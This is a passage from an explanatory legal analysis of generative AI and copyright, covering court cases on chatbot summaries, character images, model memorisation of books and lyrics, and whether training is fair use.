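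The EU's Court of Justice is considering a similar dispute in *Like Company v. Google*. Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the Court before it rules, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026, but the judges do not have to follow it. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation on 27 November.

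Like Company runs Hungarian news websites. In July 2023 one of them reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton, and someone later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026) describes the answer as an accurate summary of the article's main information, but Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports from the opinion that it included a made-up 25-metre pool and made-up critics who feared for the environment. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had urged the Court to be cautious, partly because the facts were so unclear.

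Like Company relies on a right that a 2019 EU directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, rather than on copyright in the article. Szpunar's proposed test still resembles copyright reasoning. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), an official summary of his opinion, explains that the right protects an article's expression but not the facts in it. A chatbot's answer may infringe if the system got the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

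This test combines similarity with displacement, and a publisher has to show both. If a reader only wants to know who plans to import dolphins, one sentence from Gemini may save him a visit to the website. The publisher then loses advertising income, but only because the reader has learned a fact. Judge Leval reasoned the same way about Google's book search. Szpunar rejected both the idea that a paraphrase is always lawful and Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to this use when they put articles on the open web. Still, he thought Like Company's example probably did not infringe.

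Publishers could lose most of their readers even if they win cases like this. Friedmann cites a count in which ten large technology publications lost between 30 and 90 per cent of their Google traffic after 2024. Such figures do not show whether the lost readers got an article's expression from a chatbot, got its facts from one, or went elsewhere. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) acknowledges the publishers' fear that summaries would replace their articles and threaten their survival. Szpunar also thought that intellectual property law could address only a small part of what AI would change.

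### Recognisable characters

Film studios have a stronger claim than news publishers because they invented the characters they are trying to protect. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over images of characters such as Darth Vader, Yoda, Shrek and the Minions, and Warner Bros. sued in September. Many of the prompts named the character, but Warner alleged that a prompt for a classic battle between comic-book superheroes also produced Superman and Batman without naming anyone.

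American courts protect some characters separately from the stories they appear in. Under a 2015 appeals court decision about the Batmobile, a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be consistently recognisable, and be especially distinctive to be protected. Darth Vader easily qualifies, but a generic space villain in black would not. An image of Vader can therefore infringe even if it shows him in a kitchen that appears in no *Star Wars* film. It may also displace pictures of its characters that Disney licenses for posters and clothing.

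Midjourney argues that its use of the films is fair. Some images may well have a good defence, for example if a user makes one to parody *Star Wars*. Under *Warhol*, the result depends on the purpose of the particular use, which Midjourney usually cannot know when its software makes the image. The court had not decided these points by August 2026. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios were then opposing an attempt to narrow the case.

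In China, the Guangzhou Internet Court had already decided a similar dispute in February 2024. The Chinese licensee of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, sued a company whose website produced pictures of him when users asked for them. The court found that the company had infringed both the reproduction right and the adaptation right, which are separate in Chinese law. Some pictures reproduced Ultraman's original features. Others kept those features but added new ones, and the court treated them as adaptations.

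The court awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and ordered the company to stop ordinary prompts from producing pictures of Ultraman, for instance by filtering keywords. It refused to order the company to remove Ultraman pictures from the training data, because the company used another firm's model and had not trained it.

An American court would probably have found infringement without distinguishing between the two kinds of picture, since it would apply the substantial similarity test to both. The distinction would matter more under Bracha's proposal to limit the derivative-work right to versions of a whole work, or a primary part of it, in a new medium. A new picture of Ultraman with long hair is not a version of any of his television episodes, so the copyright owner would have to rely on the reproduction right instead.

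### Style alone

Imitations of style usually fall outside copyright. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) gives an example that ChatGPT produced in the style of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*. A woman and a boy stop at a bridge, listen and hear nothing. The boy asks whether they are still going the right way, and she says yes, "because the word still mattered". The short declarative sentences and bleak landscape are recognisably McCarthy's, but the passage does not appear in his novel, and copyright does not protect a situation as general as two people walking through an empty country.

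The line is harder to draw when an imitation also takes details. In a 1987 case, the artist Saul Steinberg sued over a film poster that imitated his *New Yorker* cover of the view west from Manhattan. A federal trial judge in New York called style one ingredient of expression and found infringement. But the poster's designer had also copied the lettering, the arrangement of the scene, and particular buildings, down to their ornaments and shadows. Another artist could have drawn a different city from the same comic perspective without copying those details.

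The same issue has come up in EVOX Productions' suit against several companies over about 104,000 of the car photographs it licenses. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that in October three of the companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the outputs copied only a photographic "look". That is a good argument if the resemblance consists of a clean background and a standard angle, which any car photographer might choose. It would be much weaker if EVOX could show an output with the same reflections and framing as one of its photographs.

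Liang and Lu describe the disagreement over whether the law should change. Critics argue that buyers often value an artist's style most, and that software can now imitate it cheaply, accurately and in bulk. Defenders answer that owning a style would mean controlling a large area of future work with no clear boundary. A right over McCarthy's style might cover most spare, bleak novels written after his, including those by people who had never used a model.

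### Whether the user or the provider is liable

An infringing output involves at least the user who typed the prompt and the company whose system answered it. In the United States, infringement does not require intent, so a novelist who publishes a paragraph from ChatGPT may be liable if it comes from somebody else's book, even if she has never heard of that book. The computer scientist Aloni Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, objects that this may be unjust because users cannot reliably check whether an output infringes. He notes that some legal scholars think the novelist would not be liable, since courts have sometimes required "some element of volition or causation".

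Providers can use the same requirement in their own defence. They argue that the user decided what to ask for and that their software merely responded. The argument works well for a photocopier, which adds nothing to the page, but less well for a provider's system that supplies the ears and the robe when a user types only "Yoda".

An owner may also sue the provider for contributing to its users' infringement. This became harder in March 2026, when the Supreme Court limited such liability in a case about internet service providers. Midjourney relies on that decision. According to Law360, the studios reply that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement.

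Courts elsewhere have tended to hold the provider responsible. The company in the Guangzhou case was liable for the Ultraman pictures its users requested. A Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible when simple prompts led ChatGPT to reproduce German song lyrics. Szpunar would make a chatbot's provider liable if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps against it.

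### A test based on dependence

The economists Liang and Lu think substantial similarity is the wrong test for AI. They propose that an output should infringe an existing work if the model could not have produced it without that work in its training data. Their test rests on the same intuition as the artists' claim in *Andersen*, that a model depends on the works it learned from, but it covers only outputs for which one particular work was essential.

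They represent each work as a point whose coordinates describe its features. A model is a rule, g, that turns a collection of works C into the set of all works it could generate from them, g(C). The outputs that infringe a work c are those in g(C) that drop out when the developer removes c from the collection:

v(c, C) = g(C) \ g(C \ {c})

In one version, the model can produce anything that lies between existing works. Suppose there are only five novels, which differ only in how ornate their prose is. On a scale from 0 to 10, they score 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9.

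| Novel removed | What the model can still produce | Outputs that infringe the removed novel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | |
| The novel at 1 | 4 to 9 | From 1 up to, but not including, 4 |
| The novel at 4, 5 or 6 | 1 to 9 | None |
| The novel at 9 | 1 to 6 | Above 6, up to 9 |

An output at 3 infringes the plainest novel, even if the two share no scene or sentence, because the model could not have learned to write so plainly from the other four novels. Outputs from 4 to 6 infringe none of the novels. If another author now publishes a novel at 2 and the developer adds it to the training data, the output at 3 becomes lawful, because the model could still produce it if any one of the six novels were removed.

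In the example, even an exact copy of the novel at 5 would not infringe, because the model could have reached the same point from the novels on either side. That result would surprise most copyright lawyers. A single score exaggerates the problem, since real novels differ in many ways and few could be reconstructed from others. But Liang and Lu accept that an output may closely resemble a work and still be lawful under their test. The legal scholars Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, objected to an earlier proposal on the ground that a copyist has no defence just because he "would have copied the work from somewhere else". The same objection applies to Liang and Lu's test.

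For this reason, the test could leave authors worse off for being imitated. If the developer's collection includes an unauthorised sequel to *The Lost Night* that borrows heavily from it, the model may be able to produce similar books without Bartz's novel, and her claim then shrinks because of someone else's infringement.

Liang and Lu also work out what happens as the collection grows. If extremely unusual works are very rare, new works gradually fill the gaps, and the proportion of possible outputs that infringe falls towards zero. If authors keep producing works far from anything that came before, some outputs may depend on a single work indefinitely. Over time the test would protect highly original writers and give hardly any protection to those who write competently in a crowded genre. Current law, by contrast, gives a conventional thriller as much protection against copying as *The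 Road*.

Later creators would gain some freedom to retell ordinary stories but could lose the freedom to imitate a distinctive style. Liang and Lu observe that their definition could also apply to human creative work. If a legislature extended it to people, a novelist who had learned to write plainly from one author might infringe without reusing any of that author's expression, and the reader in *Millar v. Taylor* might need permission to write his epic. Limiting the test to AI would avoid that result but would still affect people who write with a model's help. Courts would also need a way to estimate what a model could have done without a given book, since retraining it for every lawsuit would be impractical.

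### A guarantee for careful users

Cohen leaves the definition of infringement to the courts. He wants developers to be able to promise that a careful user will not copy by accident. His idea comes from clean-room design, which software companies use to write a program that works like a competitor's. One team studies the competitor's program and describes what it does, and other programmers who have never seen the code write a new program from the description.

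Cohen asks what a user would have produced in a similar clean room, using a second model trained without *The Lost Night* or any work derived from it, such as translations. Under his standard, if a user's chance of producing something substantially similar to the novel is at most β with the second model, it must be at most κ with the real one. A developer might, for example, promise that any user whose chance is at most one in a million with the second model has a chance of at most one in ten thousand with the real one.

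The guarantee would cover a writer who asks for a thriller about an old friend's death, because she would almost never recreate Bartz's novel in the clean room, where the model has not encountered it. It would not cover a user who pasted in a chapter and told the model to repeat it, since he would copy just as easily in the clean room, and Cohen thinks he alone is to blame for that copying.

An earlier proposal, by the computer scientists Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak in 2023, compared the two models' answers to a single prompt. It required that the real model be at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the clean one to produce something similar to the protected work, or eight times as likely if k is 3. Cohen proves that a model can meet this standard and still let users copy word for word. A user can recover a little of the training data with each of many prompts. In some cases one prompt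 is enough, even if it describes only the work's unprotected ideas.

He also proves that developers can meet his standard through differential privacy, a way of training that adds random noise to limit how much any single item in the data can affect the model. For the proof, he assumes that the data contain at most one item derived from any copyrighted work. This condition is hard to meet for a famous novel such as *A Game of Thrones*, because the web is full of excerpts from it and fan fiction based on it. The developer would also have to know which works derive from which, and this can be what the parties dispute in court. Cohen concedes that nobody is likely to clean enough data to train a large general-purpose model this way, though it may be practical for smaller collections.

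If developers adopted the standard, people who write with AI could use the ideas and style of existing books with much less risk of accidentally copying a passage. Authors would gain some protection against unintended copies, but no new control over imitators. Cohen also proposes a policy for deciding who should bear the cost when a model copies anyway. Under this policy, a careful user could seek compensation from the provider, even if the law still held her liable to the author.

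## Whether a trained model is itself a copy or a derivative work

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, a set of language models whose weights anyone can download. If those weights contain a copy of a novel, or are a derivative work of it, every download makes another copy. Meta would then need the novelist's permission or a defence such as fair use, even if no user asked the model for a line of the book.

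In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) counted about 105,000 downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from a single website in May 2025. If the model has been downloaded a million times since its release, which is their cautious guess, Meta may have distributed a million unlawful copies of any book it contains. American courts can order infringing copies destroyed. They can also award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, or the owner's actual losses if she prefers. The $150,000 limit doesn't rise with the number of downloads, so a developer's exposure depends heavily on how many books its model contains.

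OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and so make far fewer copies of them. A strict reading of the law would therefore treat open models more harshly than closed ones. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for this difference.

### The claim that a model is based on its training data

The statute's words "based upon" can be read to cover the model as well as its output. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Bracha quotes, have argued that a model is a derivative work because it is "based on" its training data.

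Richard Kadrey and other writers made a similar claim when they sued Meta in 2023. They said the Llama models were infringing derivative works because the models could not function without the expressive information Meta had extracted from the writers' books. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the claim on 20 November 2023 and called it "nonsensical". He saw no way to understand the models themselves as a recasting or adaptation of any of the books. He ruled on the complaint alone, before either side had produced evidence of what Llama could reproduce.

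Bracha thinks Chhabria was right. He compares a model to a spreadsheet that records how often certain phrases appear in a group of texts. Whoever compiled the spreadsheet needed the texts, but nobody can read them in the spreadsheet.

One objection is that an MP3 file also consists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, yet it is a copy of a song. Bracha replies that the file represents one particular song, while a model represents patterns drawn from a very large number of works and has many lawful uses. That reply seems weak for any book the model can output word for word, because a hard disk also holds many works and has many lawful uses, but still contains a copy of each file on it. Bracha's argument is strongest for models that produce nothing substantially similar to the works they were trained on, and he mostly limits it to those models.

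Copyright owners can find some support in *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998). Micro Star sold a disc of player-designed levels for the video game *Duke Nukem 3D*. The files on the disc contained instructions for which pictures the player's own copy of the game should show and where, but none of the pictures themselves. The Ninth Circuit still held that the levels infringed the derivative-work right. An owner could argue that a model's weights, too, are instructions for producing protected expression. But each level file reliably called up pictures already stored in the game, while a model may or may not produce a given passage when asked.

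A model also cannot hold everything its developer trained it on. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that his company had compressed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. The artists suing Stability quoted him as evidence that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of their pictures. Four gigabytes divided among two billion images is two bytes per image, about enough for two letters of text. A file of that size could not hold all the pictures in recognisable form, although it could hold a few of them quite well. The claim that a model copies its training data therefore has to be tested one work at a time.

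### How researchers measure memorisation

Anyone who has a language model's weights can calculate how likely the model is to continue a book's text word for word. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the individual tokens, each worked out as if the model had already produced all the earlier ones correctly. For a passage of 50 tokens that follows a given opening:

p(passage | opening) = p(w₁ | opening) × p(w₂ | opening, w₁) × … × p(w₅₀ | opening, w₁, … , w₄₉)

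Small differences in token probability compound quickly. If the model gives each of the passage's 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, the product is about 0.61, so the model will reproduce the passage in roughly six attempts out of ten. At 0.90 each, the product is about 0.005, or one attempt in 200. At 0.50 each, it is about one in a quadrillion. A writer usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, so a model that has only learned good English will almost never produce the same 50 tokens as a particular novelist. Even a probability of one in a thousand is therefore strong evidence that the passage itself is in the weights.

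Cooper and colleagues applied this calculation to 14 open models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection. They picked 100 at random. The other 100 included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by the writers who were suing Meta. They divided each book into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 stretches for *The Great Gatsby*. For each stretch, they supplied the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50. They counted a stretch as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent for each token.

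To check that passages were not meeting this threshold by coincidence, they ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting Llama 3.1's training data. No passage came close to the threshold, apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, which appear in many other places. In one novel, the most likely passage had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion.

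The results varied enormously between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* novel, but averaged over random passages from Books3, the figure was only about 0.6 per cent. On its own, that average seems to support developers who call memorisation a rare fault. The table shows how much of a book's text falls within passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Kadrey, and Pythia is an open model built for research.

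| Book | Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| *Harry Potter* | Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Meta and the makers of Pythia had trained all three models on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data does not show that a model has memorised it. Larger models generally memorise more than smaller ones, and models generally memorise more of popular books than of obscure ones, partly because fans and reviewers repeat the text of popular books across the web. A developer's choices also affect how much a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, but two Chinese models of similar size had memorised only 4 and 6 per cent. Developers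 can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data.

These figures are minimums, because a low score may mean only that the researchers used too short a prompt. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when prompted with 50 tokens of the novel, and nearly 80 per cent when prompted with 800.

On the other hand, a test that feeds a model half of a book to recover the other half is no use to a pirate, who would need the book first. *Harry Potter* was an exception. Starting from a few words of the first chapter, the researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to produce the whole 304-page novel, with a 99.2 per cent match to the original. When they tried the same with *Sandman Slim*, the model wrote new prose about Kadrey's hero instead of reproducing the book. Other researchers have also recovered long, nearly exact passages of copyrighted books from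 closed commercial models.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 70B may be a derivative work of *Harry Potter*, because it incorporates a substantial amount of that novel's expression, but not of most of the books they tested. This claim is much narrower than the one Chhabria rejected, and it does not depend on the words "based upon". It would also make class actions difficult, since each author would have to show that a particular model had memorised her own book. On this theory, J. K. Rowling would have a strong case against Meta, but Kadrey, who sued the company, would have almost no case over *Sandman Slim*.

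### When a probability amounts to a copy

Two members of that team, Lemley and Cooper (2026), examine what such probabilities mean in law in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. They argue that American courts will probably find a copy in a model only if someone can get the work out of it with relatively little effort. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, including Meta in Kadrey's suit, though the argument does not favor developers on every point.

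The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed" in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, with the help of a machine if necessary. Any storage format can qualify, even model weights that look nothing like prose. Lemley and Cooper add that the definition is badly drafted. It says that a work is fixed when the author, or someone acting with the author's authority, puts it into a copy, which taken literally would mean that no unauthorised copy is a copy at all. Courts have sensibly ignored this literal reading, but the flaw means that the wording alone cannot settle a hard case.

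A trained model is hard to classify because it may answer the same prompt differently each time. Older technologies seldom raised this problem. A compressed photograph loses some detail, but the file produces the same slightly blurred picture whenever someone opens it. A word processor can produce every sentence in *Harry Potter*, but nobody thinks it contains the novel, because the user would have to type the whole book. Lemley and Cooper suggest asking how much the user has to supply. A file name is enough to retrieve a stored document, and a few opening words are enough to retrieve *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. They think a court would probably call that model a copy of the book.

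They reach the opposite conclusion about *Sandman Slim*, which they could not extract even after thousands of attempts. Some works fall between these two and emerge only occasionally. Suppose a model reproduces a chapter once in 1,000 attempts and writes something different the other 999 times. Nobody would say that the model already contained the 999 other texts, since it can produce more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lemley and Cooper doubt that it contained the matching text either. They compare such a model to the ingredients for a meal rather than the meal itself.

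They also give the best reason to doubt this comparison. If the memorised chapter has a probability of one in 1,000 and every alternative one in 100 million, the chapter is 100,000 times as likely as any other text. That is hard to explain unless the weights contain the chapter in some form. A user who set the software to search for the most probable text, instead of choosing tokens at random, might get the chapter every time. The 0.1 per cent threshold in the book study is therefore a scientific standard for detecting memorisation, and a court could not simply adopt it as the legal definition of a copy.

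A test based on effort also makes the result depend on extraction methods, which researchers keep improving. Under the proposed test, a model could contain no copy of *Beloved* when its developer releases it and contain one two years later, although its weights have not changed. That is hard to square with Lemley and Cooper's insistence that a model either has memorised a text or has not, whether or not anyone can prove it. If better methods only reveal a copy that was there all along, the effort needed to extract it should not have mattered.

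Lemley and Cooper accept that their answer is unsatisfying. They would prefer liability to depend only on whether a model's outputs infringe, whatever its weights contain. Bracha thinks copyright already works that way, because a copy that communicates nothing to anyone does not take the author's expression. Lemley and Cooper sympathise with this view but doubt that American courts would agree. Courts have protected unpublished letters, which their authors never meant the public to read, and have held that an unused copy can infringe.

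Even if a model contains a copy, its developer might not be liable. Courts sometimes excuse copying as trivial, for example when a painting appears out of focus in the background of a film. Lemley and Cooper think a judge could extend that rule to a book that users cannot practically extract from a model. The developer could also argue that the copy in the weights is fair use for the same reasons as the copies it made for training, although that argument is harder for a company that sells or distributes the model itself.

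No American court has decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorised. Courts in London and Munich reached opposite results on related questions within a week of each other in November 2025.

### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies and won most of its case on 11 November 2025. According to the official text of the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics of all nine songs. When GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, it gave slightly altered versions of the lyrics. ChatGPT did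 not search the web for these answers, so the lyrics had to come from the model.

OpenAI argued that its models store no training data and reflect only what they have learned from the data as a whole. It said the probabilities that link one word to the next do not exist until the model processes a user's question. It also said that GEMA had provoked the answers through repeated attempts and that the chatbot did not give them consistently. GEMA replied that the weights stay the same after training and always produce the same probabilities for the same question. It attributed the variation to software that OpenAI had chosen to add, which picks among the likely tokens partly at random.

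The court ruled that the lyrics were in the model and that this was a reproduction under German copyright law. It found that the texts were too long and complex to have appeared by chance, as PwC's *LG München* reports. The ruling did not depend on identifying a separate block of data that contained a song. Training had broken the lyrics up into parameters, but they were still physically fixed in the model, and a user could retrieve them in readable form with a prompt. Datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal website, summarizes the ruling as holding that it is enough for the model to contain the texts in reproducible form.

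German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections to find patterns. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court applied this exception to the copies OpenAI made when it prepared its training data, but not to copies that training left in the model. As GEMA had argued, a memorised lyric does not contribute to such analysis.

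The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to disclose its revenue from the infringements. It also held the company liable for damages. OpenAI had told the court that nobody yet knows how to remove a particular text from a trained model. Lemley and Cooper agree that this is very difficult and can damage a model's other abilities. A developer may therefore have to buy a licence, train a new model or withdraw the old one, and the owners of nine songs could gain bargaining power over a system built from millions of works. The order had less practical effect on OpenAI, because it had already withdrawn GPT-4, one of the two models, from its German chatbot in April 2025.

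LG München I treated the memorised lyrics as reproductions, not adaptations. Its order mentions altered versions only in connection with ChatGPT's answers. The decision therefore supports the view that a model can contain copies, but not the broader theory that a model is a derivative of everything in its training data.

### Getty's photographs and Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about copying during training because it could not show that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. Getty also could not use the British adaptation right, because that right covers literary, dramatic and musical works but not photographs.

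Getty relied instead on a rule against importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" made abroad. The rule covers an article if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, and lawyers usually invoke it against shipments of pirated books or discs. Getty argued that the model was such an article because Stability had copied Getty's photographs while making it. Getty did not argue that the weights stored those photographs.

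Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted on 4 November 2025 that an article could be intangible, such as a model that users download. But she held that an article must itself be a copy to be an infringing copy. Because the weights had never contained Getty's photographs, Stability's copying of the photographs to train the model did not make the model an infringing copy. In a passage that Lemley and Cooper quote, she noted that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images and that a single image has only a limited effect on the weights.

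### Whether the two rulings conflict

The two courts had different evidence. In Munich, GEMA showed that ChatGPT repeated the lyrics of nine songs in answer to simple questions. In London, Getty did not try to prove that Stable Diffusion had memorised any particular photograph. Lemley and Cooper's test would fit both outcomes, because only GEMA showed that it could easily extract the works from the model.

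The courts also faced different legal questions. The Munich court had to decide whether OpenAI itself had reproduced the lyrics, and some of the servers holding its models were in Germany. The London court had to decide whether a product made elsewhere was an infringing copy. The two countries' definitions of copying differ less. German law follows an EU directive that covers direct and indirect reproduction in any form, and the British statute includes storing a work in any medium by electronic means.

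English and German law could conflict if someone proved in London that a model had memorised a picture. Researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the model would be a copy of such a picture, even though the picture was scattered across the weights. An English judge could agree, since Smith's decision concerned a model that had never stored the works. But a judge who relied more on the remark about pixel values might say that weights never store pictures, and the two countries would then treat the same model differently.

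Either decision could change on appeal. In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". OpenAI has appealed to the higher regional court in Munich, and the German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the appeal was still pending on 31 July. That day, GEMA won another case in the same lower court, against the music generator Suno, though that judgment was not yet final. Among other things, the order, published as LG München I (2026), forbids Suno from copying the songs in the United States to train a music model.

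Lawyers have received the OpenAI judgment with some caution. Förster (2026), a German law professor, reports that some German scholars agree that a memorised lyric is a reproduction. A commentator on the legal blog TechnoLlama found parts of the reasoning helpful and others unconvincing, and suggested that the EU's Court of Justice might eventually have to settle the matter. The Munich appeal court can ask the Court of Justice whether a work that exists only as a model's weights counts as a reproduction, and the answer would bind courts in every member state.

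## Whether copying works to train a model is fair use

A developer copies every work it trains on, including the many that its model never memorises. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, can reproduce hardly any of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had the whole novel in its training data. If that copying infringes, every author in the collection may have a claim, but if it is fair use, most have none, because they cannot point to an output or model weights that contain their expression.

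American courts have reached different results so far. In June 2025 a California judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use. In September 2026 a federal appeals court held that ROSS's training on Westlaw's headnotes was not fair use. The largest dispute, against OpenAI and Microsoft, is before a judge in New York.

### Copying that readers never see

Developers mainly argue that training is a non-expressive use, meaning that they copy works to analyse them and do not convey the authors' expression to anyone. The law professor Matthew Sag has defended this principle since 2009. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, submitted to the court in the OpenAI case, that technical copying is fair if it communicates no original expression to a new audience and does no other significant harm to the market.

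The principle draws on several older cases. In the early 1990s Accolade, a video-game maker, wanted its games to run on Sega's Genesis console. Its engineers copied the code of Sega's games, studied it to learn what the console required, and then wrote their own games. The federal appeals court for the western states held in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) that the copying was fair use because Accolade had no other way to learn the console's functional requirements, which copyright does not protect.

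The company behind Turnitin, a plagiarism detector, stored students' essays to compare them with later ones. Four high-school students sued, and in 2009 another appeals court ruled for the company, which used the essays to detect copying and not for their literary merit. In 2014 the New York appeals court allowed a group of university libraries to keep scans of millions of books for a search tool. The tool listed the pages that contained a word but did not show their text. A year later the same court approved Google's book search, which did show short extracts.

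On this reasoning, training a model on Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* is fair use because the developer uses the book to adjust the model's weights, and someone who later asks the model for a recipe sees none of the book's sentences.

The argument depends on what the model produces. A developer whose chatbot regularly recited novels would be conveying the novels' expression, however technical the copying was. Sag would judge this by the outputs people get under realistic conditions, so a researcher who extracts a chapter by feeding the model half of the book would prove little about fair use.

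### Using works for the way they are written

Copyright owners answer that the older cases involved a different kind of copying. Turnitin copied essays to help teachers find matches, not to train a model that writes essays. Developers also want books for the quality of their writing, as the judge in Bartz's case found Anthropic did.

The Copyright Alliance argues in its brief in the OpenAI case that training has no transformative purpose, and that the *Warhol* decision significantly undermines the fair-use rulings on which developers rely. If a company copies thrillers so that it can sell a service that writes thrillers, a copyright owner can argue under *Warhol* that the service and the books have the same purpose, since both are for people who want something exciting to read.

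Sag dismisses as vague the claims that models "absorb" expressive value. He has a point about most books, since a model keeps something closer to a skill than to a text, and copyright does not cover skill. *Sega* also shows that copying can be fair even when the copier later competes with the copyright owner, because Accolade sold its games to Sega's customers.

But Accolade was looking for something that copyright does not protect. A developer that trains on novels to improve its model's prose is also looking for something unprotected, general lessons about writing, but it can learn them only from the quality of particular authors' expression. Courts that focus on what the public receives will tend to favour the developer, while courts that focus on why the developer wanted the work and what it intended to sell have more reason to favour the author.

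### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware took the second approach on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the court's decision as the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded ROSS after entering an IBM competition. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in plain English and get relevant passages from judicial decisions. ROSS had about ten million decisions to search, none under copyright, but it first had to train its software to recognize a good answer.

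ROSS hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, each marked as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. If a headnote stated that a landlord who accepts rent after learning of a breach cannot evict the tenant for it, a writer could turn that into a question by rearranging a few words. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had already linked to the headnote.

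ROSS advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at a similar price, and some law firms switched. ROSS closed in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, but the case continued. In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas left fair use to a jury. He changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the appeals court, first held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, then turned to fair use. Brinsa (2026) goes through her reasoning factor by factor in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*.

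ROSS argued that its purpose was different because it never showed a headnote to anyone. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference. But Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find the law, and ROSS used them to build a product that does the same. The court called the use "minimally transformative, at best". Google's book search could send readers to the books, while ROSS wanted customers to leave Westlaw. *Sega* did not help ROSS either, because ROSS could have written its questions from the ten million free decisions. The court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying," and ROSS had used the headnotes to save time.

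The nature of the headnotes slightly favoured ROSS, since they were published and largely factual. On the amount used, ROSS said it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 22,000. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work and that ROSS had taken more than it needed. On the market effect, ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw itself.

The ruling on the amount copied could affect other developers. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Bibas had decided the second and third factors for ROSS. On the third, the amount copied, he looked at how much of the headnotes reached the public, and none did. The appeals court instead asked how much ROSS had needed to copy. Generative AI companies would much prefer Bibas's test, because they copy entire works and show the public little of them.

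Authors Alliance, which favours wide access to knowledge, objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court "gets merger wrong" and does fair use a disservice. Under the merger rule, copyright does not protect a sentence if its idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the sentence would protect the idea too. Headnotes are an obvious candidate for merger, because an editor summarising a point of law has to be accurate and usually stays close to the judge's wording. If merger had applied to the headnotes, ROSS would not have needed a fair use defence. The court left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's exact words can be copyrighted.

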